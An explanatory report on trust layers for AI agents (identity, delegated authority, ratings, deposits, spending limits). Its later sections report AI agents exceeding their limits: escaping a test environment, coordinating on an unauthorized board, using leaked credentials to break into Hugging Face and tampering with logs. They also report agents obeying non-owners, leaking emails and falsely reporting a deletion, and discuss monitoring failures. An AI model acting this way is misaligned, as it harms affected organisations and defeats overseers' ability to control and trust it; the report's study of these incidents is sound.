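The standard's designers expect callers to choose which reviewers to believe, and outside services to rate the reviewers, rather than presenting the raw average as a trustworthy score. Xiong and colleagues found that this second layer of checks doesn't exist yet. They recommend medians, fixed scales, proof of payment and a limit on each funder's influence. Proof of payment alone would be weak, since an operator can pay its own agent and get the money back, losing only the transaction fee.

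Identities under Ethereum's *ERC-8004* are also transferable, so a careful operator can sell its agent's name, with the ratings attached, to a careless one. The registry for independent checks, which could have provided better evidence than ratings, had no confirmed deployment on the three blockchains during the study. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites another study of early adoption that also found many registrations and little activity.

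Registrations have since grown much faster than use. In October, ASPERN's *Independent evidence and risk intelligence for autonomous capital*, a page from a commercial tracker, counted 941,317 registrations, and 683 of the 2,579 agent hosts it contacted answered. By early December, ASPERN's *Where anyone was rated* counted 2,361,344 registrations. Of 2,520 hosts, 756 responded, but only 369 returned a successful response. Ten addresses had written 34% of the 912,753 ratings, and 92% of rated agents had a single rater. A travel agent that looked up an unfamiliar booking agent in the registry would usually find no useful rating.

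### Scores that others can check

Some newer systems require better evidence for each rating. Chard (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, presents Cairn, where agents look up a service before using it and submit a rating with evidence afterward. It uses a Beta model, which in its simplest form estimates the chance of success from s successes and f failures as

(s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

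Three successes give an estimate of 80%, and 300 give 99.7%, so a short perfect record doesn't produce a near-certain estimate. Cairn also gives older ratings less weight. If the weight halved every 30 days, 300 successes from two months ago would count as 75, and the estimate would fall to 98.7%. Chard tested the scoring against lying and collusion in simulations, and also reports a case study with agents in production.

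*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes MolTrust, a system the author's own company has run since March 2026. Both parties to a transaction sign a record of it, and the system anchors the records on a public blockchain. A registry combines them into a trust score. Anyone can check the signatures without asking MolTrust, though one company still runs the registry.

Kroehl also proposes a way for rival companies in a shared marketplace to check whether the marketplace's owner follows the agreed admission rules. The check combines five conditions that anyone can recompute from public data. Enough time must have passed since the group set the thresholds, and there must be enough qualified participants from enough independent clusters. No participant may hold too much of the voting weight, and no cluster may hold too large a share of the total. The system identifies clusters from who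 endorses whom, so copies that mainly endorse each other should count as one cluster.

An agent that recomputes a score can discover that the registry's owner changed a number or ignored a rule, but not that two colluding agents signed a record of a sale that never took place.

### Deposits and limits

A deposit can deter cheating even by an agent with no history. If cheating gains G and the victim or a referee detects it with probability d, a stake S deters a cheat that cares only about money when

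dS > G.

If an agent gains 100 by cheating and is caught one time in five, it must stand to lose more than 500 for cheating to be unprofitable on average. This assumes that it keeps the 100 even when caught. If it has to return the money, a stake of more than 400 is enough.

The stake has to cover everything the agent could gain before anyone catches it. An agent with a single deposit of 501 could cheat 50 customers on the same day, gain 5,000 and lose only the deposit. Wrong verdicts also cost honest agents money. If referees wrongly punish them in 1% of transactions, they lose an average of about 5 per transaction, which may exceed their profit. Hu and Rong add that large deposits favor rich operators, and that a stake won't stop an attacker who accepts the loss to do damage. A stake also won't prevent an agent from honestly misreading the fare rules, although it gives the owner a reason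 to pay for a better model.

Few agents operate under arrangements such as staking or insurance yet. The survey *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) finds that most work on such mechanisms consists of partial protocols, proposals and single prototypes.

With limits in place, the travel agent needs to know less about a stranger. If 1% of the booking agent's quotes lead to a worthless €240 ticket, each booking carries an expected loss of €2.40. If the payment agent releases the money only after the airline confirms the refund terms, a wrong quote leads to little more than another search. Hu and Rong propose four levels of control along these lines. For reading public information, an agent's own claims and available credentials are enough. Small, reversible payments require signed requests, narrow permissions and a small deposit. Large payments require proofs or several independent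 checks, and actions that could endanger life also require human oversight.

Such limits work well for payments, which the payment agent can hold back or reverse. They help much less with the contract summary, because the hired agent can get it wrong without any special permissions. The planner has to test the agent on similar contracts or check the clauses itself.

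## What would a trust layer have to provide, and which parts could better models replace?

A planner that checks contract clauses itself still can't tell who sent them or who will pay if a mistake gets through. Each mechanism described so far solves only part of the problem of dealing with an unfamiliar agent. A trust layer would combine these mechanisms in infrastructure that agents from different makers can share.

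A better base model can replace the parts of a trust layer that only supply judgment. Other parts supply information the receiver lacks, such as which key signed a message, or powers that no model has by itself, such as the power to order a refund.

| What goes wrong | Function needed | Maturity in late 2026 | Could a better model replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impostor sends a message | Identity | Good inside one company, patchy between companies | No |
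| A genuine agent exceeds its permission | Narrowed authority | Early products for payments, mostly drafts elsewhere | No, though honest agents would overstep less |
| An agent reports work it hasn't done, or runs different software than advertised | Evidence of execution | Attestation is available, outside receipts are rare, and proofs are prototypes | Partly, if the operator is honest |
| An agent misreads a message or gives a wrong answer | Content checks | Strong for code and formal proofs, weak for prose | Largely, if the agent has the facts it needs |
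| A receiver relies on an agent that is often wrong | Track record | Ratings exist but rarely mean much | No, though it would matter less if most agents were reliable |
| Two parties disagree about what happened | Arbitration | Little designed for agents | It could do the referee's work but not enforce the ruling |
| A harmful action goes through | Undo and liability | Refunds exist, but it is often unclear who pays | No, though people would need it less often |

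### The case for each entry

Verifying an agent's identity requires a signature because even the best model can't tell a forged message from an identical genuine one. A better model would spot clumsy forgeries and insist on a signature more often, but forgers can use better models too.

The tools for identity exist, but few operators use them. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) reports an April survey of more than 1,900 MCP servers, 99.4% of which had no cryptographic identity check, message signing or protection against replayed messages. Sharif runs a company in this field, and the survey predates MCP's July revision. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), the head of the FIDO Alliance also said that confirming who is behind an agent's purchase is an unresolved problem.

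Narrowed authority is similar. A more capable booking agent would buy the wrong thing less often, but the payment agent would still need a signed permission because it can't see what the traveler wants. Work on this is furthest along in payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes three protocols. Google's records the user's approval in signed mandates, OpenAI and Stripe's is for checkout, and Visa's authenticates agents to merchants. The paper also proposes a fix for tokens such as AIP's, which don't stop an agent from spending €240 twice. The proposed system sets the amount aside from the total limit before it issues a single-use credential.

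Evidence of execution protects against careless agents and dishonest operators. A better model should invent fewer tool results, so an honest operator might need less of this evidence, but a dishonest one could still run a cheaper model than it advertises or instruct its agent to lie.

Better models could reduce the need for content checks the most. If a share e of quotes is wrong, a check catches a share d of those, and each wrong quote costs L, then checking a quote is worth up to

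e × d × L,

ignoring false alarms. If 1% of quotes are wrong, the check catches 80% of them and a worthless ticket costs €240, the check is worth €1.92 per quote. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.1%, it is worth only 19 cents, and some checks will no longer pay for themselves.

This reasoning doesn't justify dropping identity checks when impostors are rare, because impostors prefer targets that don't check. Better models also can't replace a content check if they lack the facts. In the puzzle experiments, the loss from splitting information between two agents shrank more slowly than the agents' own errors.

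No model can work out an unfamiliar agent's history from its card. A track record also shows how the operator behaves, for example whether it pays refunds. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore separates an identity credential, which shows who is acting and with what authority, from a profile, which is a limited claim about reliability. It also notes that agent platforms increasingly issue identifiers in their own formats, which will make it harder to combine records from several platforms.

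A capable model could read the signed quote, the fare rules and the logs, and propose a ruling on a dispute within seconds. But the companies would have to agree to accept the ruling, and someone would have to enforce it. The arbitrating model should also be different from either party's model, or it may repeat the misreading that caused the dispute.

Better agents would leave fewer mistakes to undo, but they can't settle who owes compensation. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, points out that calling software an "agent" doesn't make it a legal person or determine who pays when it goes wrong.

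### Three layered designs

Sharif's framework, an individual IETF draft, has five layers, each meant to answer one question.

1. Identity: Who is acting?
2. Authorization: Is the agent permitted to do this?
3. Attestation: Who vouches for the claims about it?
4. Evidence: What can others verify independently?
5. Trust: Should anyone rely on this agent in the future?

An agent carries a signed "passport" with its name, public key, issuer, user and expiry date. Before a service acts on a request, a "Trust Gate" checks the passport, the agent's trust level, the service's policy, limits such as a spending cap, and whether the issuer has revoked the passport. If any check fails, the gate refuses the request.

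OpenAgenet, the pilot network that Xu describes, concentrates on what happens before two agents start working together. Besides its registrars and its central service, "Root", it has search services that return signed results. Companies can adopt it in stages. At L0, an agent is only registered. At L1, others check its credentials before dealing with it, and at L2, both sides sign their messages. L3 adds controls such as limits on delegation and keys stored in hardware.

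*Agent-to-Agent Finance* proposes a broader stack with eight layers: discovery, identity, authorization, payment, execution, verification, reputation and governance. It specifies the functions a system should have but not the technology to use.

| Function | Sharif's framework | OpenAgenet | *Agent-to-Agent Finance* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Signed passport | Identifier accepted by the Root service | Included |
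| Narrowed authority | Signed chain, at most five handoffs by default | Delegation limits at L3 | Included |
| Evidence of execution | Code attestation and linked logs | Signed requests and responses | Included under verification |
| Content checks | None | Left to applications | Verification compares outcomes with claims |
| Track record | Lists what to consider but gives no formula | Left to others | Included |
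| Arbitration | Appeals by agents that a service refuses | Covers the network's operators, not bookings | Included under governance |
| Undo and liability | None | None | Governance allocates responsibility |

None of the five layers tests whether an answer is right, although Sharif calls them necessary and together sufficient for trust between agents. An agent could pass the manual security audit required for the framework's highest trust level and still misread fare rules every day. Sharif lists threats that the framework doesn't cover, including deceived models, hijacked user accounts and malicious issuers, but doesn't mention honest mistakes.

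The draft also describes its log in two incompatible ways. One version is an ordinary hash-chained log. In the other, the hash covers only the previous request and response, so whoever keeps the log could change an entry's time or the agent's name without breaking the chain. Neither version can show that a response was genuine, and neither can receipts that a booking company signs itself.

Xu is more explicit about what OpenAgenet leaves out, including hallucination, misrepresented abilities, malicious tools and economic reputation. Xu's team has also prepared three example applications, including one for online shopping. All three passed their offline checks, 21 in total, but still need live tests.

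### One booking, followed twice

Suppose the traveler wants a refundable ticket for at most €300. An impostor copies the booking company's Agent Card and certificate and offers a refundable ticket for €240. In a second case, the real booking agent answers honestly but misreads the fare table. It quotes €240, the non-refundable fare, for a refundable ticket that costs €290.

| Layer | Impostor | Honest agent with the wrong fare |
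|---|---|---|
| Identity | Fails, because it lacks the private key | Passes |
| Narrowed authority | Fails, because the permission names the real agent's key | Passes, because €240 is within the limit |
| Evidence of execution | Fails, because it can't sign with the real agent's key | Passes, because the approved software ran a real search |
| Track record | Can't claim the real agent's record | Passes, because nearly all earlier quotes were right |
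| Content check | May pass, if it copied a real fare | Fails, because the airline's rules rule out a refund |

The travel agent stops the impostor at the first check, while the honest agent fails only the last one, reading the fare rules. If nobody does that check, the payment agent charges €240 and the airline issues the ticket, with every signature and log in order. The traveler discovers the mistake only when she cancels.

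At that point, the booking company can't deny its signed promise of a refund, and the airline's signed rules show that the promise was wrong. A referee could order the booking company to pay the €240. If the travel agent notices the error before paying, it can instead buy the €290 ticket, which is still within the traveler's limit.

The impostor would get further with a web address that resembles the booking company's, because it would pass the identity check under its own name. If the travel agent found that address through a search and didn't realize it was the wrong one, the agent would issue the permission to the impostor's key, and the impostor would pass the authority check as well. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) cites research in which false Agent Cards still influenced which agent was chosen. The remaining protections would be the impostor's lack of a track record and a rule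 that the payment agent pays only the airline.

### Agents of Chaos

Real cases are messier than the booking example. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents running on Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 their own email accounts, chat access and file storage. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

Some agents accepted false identities, which a signature check would address. But they also carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, and one handed over a list of 124 emails. Knowing who was asking would not have prevented this. The agents also needed limits on what each person could ask for, preferably enforced by software outside the model.

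Agents also reported work they hadn't done. One said it had deleted a confidential message, but its owner could still see the message in the mailbox. The agent had instead disabled its own email program, which the owner had to reinstall by hand. A receipt from the email provider would have exposed the false report. Before acting, the agent had asked the person who made the request, rather than its owner, for confirmation.

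The study shows that such failures happen but doesn't measure how often. Shapira and colleagues also ignored the agent software's security advice, which warns against letting several people use one agent. Better models might well report their work more accurately and recognize more suspicious requests. Researchers can now test this more cheaply. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreates publicly reported incidents in isolated environments and tests five current models on them, for about $3.28 per incident.

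### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking security tests escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorized message board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of an independent investigation. They shared discoveries, divided the work and sometimes called themselves a swarm.

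Identity checks alone would not have prevented this, because every agent could have proved that it belonged to OpenAI. Narrower authority might have helped more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from other agents. One agent hesitated because an action seemed unauthorized, then went ahead when another agent told it to. A signed chain of permissions would have shown that the other agent had no right to approve the action. But a permission system would not have stopped agents from bypassing it with leaked credentials and unknown software flaws, which they also used.

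The agents also tried to tamper with logs, so their own records would have been poor evidence. Useful logs have to be stored where the agents can't reach them.

Greater capability made the incident possible, since weaker models could not have found and combined the flaws. The models' disposition and surroundings mattered too. Some agents read the message board and refused to take part. In tests after the incident, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure dropped more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Most of the activity came from tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved, which made up 198 of the 898 tasks in the test but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI now trains its models to stop safely when a task seems impossible and to distrust unauthorized instructions.

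The incident exposes a gap in the requirements table, which covers dealings between two parties but not monitoring of the whole group. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but that monitoring wasn't running on these tests. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson warns that monitoring each agent separately can miss a harmful task that agents have divided into harmless-looking parts. Anderson also recommends monitors from a different model family, because copies of a model may make the same mistakes. This precaution is sensible, although mixing families reduced shared mistakes only slightly in tests with true and false claims.

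Anderson describes a related case in which the UK's AI Security Institute found Anthropic's Mythos 5 using online accounts that other agents had created. An account name therefore doesn't reliably identify the agent using the account.

Outsiders have limited knowledge of the Hugging Face incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had six days at OpenAI for their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked for an analysis of only one week in July, although OpenAI's own account traces the first message to May.

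### What a trust layer would cost

The cryptography adds little delay, but spreading updates through a network takes longer. When Xu's team registered 2,000 entries across three computers, it took a median of about eight minutes for all of them to appear in both search services. If a revocation spread as slowly, a thief could keep using a stolen identity in the meantime. Content checks and requests for human approval are slower still.

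Checks can also stop legitimate work. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) tests attacks on three agent protocols with 975 matched pairs of tasks. It finds large differences between how often an attack succeeds locally and how often it changes the outcome of the whole task. A guard that reacts to every local deviation may therefore block many tasks that would have ended well, so the benchmark reports both the reduction in risk and how many tasks agents still complete.

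Whoever issues credentials gains power over who can do business. An issuer could refuse a competitor, raise its fees or revoke a critic's identity. In a published snapshot of OpenAgenet, the "Official Registrar" held 18,938 of 22,088 entries, or 86%. Such concentration is unsurprising in a pilot, but it could persist if other companies come to rely on the same registrar. Xu acknowledges that someone who took control of the network's governance or obtained the Root service's signing key could produce evidence that looks valid. Sharif recommends public logs of every passport issued, which would help people detect abuse but not prevent it.

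Some designs spread this power more widely. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, each organization issues identities only under its own name and decides which other issuers to accept, so there is no common root authority. *NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) has no registration authority. Operators control their own identities, and agents vouch for each other, but new identities are easy to create, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

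Small developers could find the requirements hard to meet. In Sharif's framework, a passport signed by its own developer is normally treated as no better than none. Most business uses require a passport from an issuer that the receiving service already accepts, and the top level requires a manual audit. If an audit cost €20,000, it would add 2 cents to each booking for a company with a million bookings a year, but €4 for one with 5,000. Reserving audits for high-risk actions would reduce small developers' disadvantage.

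A trust layer could increase errors if it leads receivers to check less. Suppose 2% of quotes are wrong and a content check catches 80% of the wrong ones. A travel agent that checks half of all quotes accepts wrong ones in 1.2% of cases. If it checks only one in ten because the quotes carry a "verified" badge, the rate rises to 1.84%, even though the badge is genuine. Models seem prone to this mistake, since in earlier experiments they gave up more right answers when a peer had an impressive title.

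### Limits that work without evidence

All these designs assume that agents identify themselves, but many won't. Loosemore points out that some agents work through the user's own browser or phone, so a service detects the same account, device and cookies as it would if the user were clicking. A valid login then shows that someone controls the account, but not that a person made the request.

He therefore recommends checking any evidence an agent offers and limiting what any user or agent can do. The limits include spending caps, a fresh confirmation before an important action, a receipt for the user, and a way to reverse the result. They work against both impostors and honest mistakes, and the service doesn't have to know which it is dealing with.

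A daily spending cap limits an account's losses, whatever model or software makes the payments. If the cap is €300 and the owner notices a problem within two days, she loses no more than €600. But a thief with access to 1,000 such accounts could still take €300,000 in a day, so the service must also limit how much any new recipient can collect.

Confirmation works only if the agent can't give it itself. An agent that controls the user's browser and email can click "yes" or open a confirmation link, so the request should go to a separate device or require a fingerprint. It should also state the exact action, such as "Pay €240 for a non-refundable ticket". The traveler might then catch the honest booking agent's mistake, provided the wording came from the airline's data and not from the agent's summary.

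Limits also have drawbacks. Low caps block legitimate purchases, and people who receive too many requests stop reading them. Limits are also much less useful for preventing harm from disclosure, because nobody can recall a medical record that an agent has sent to a stranger in the way a bank can reverse a payment. Loosemore finds the early payment schemes promising but doesn't know whether the same approach will work for benefits, health care or housing.
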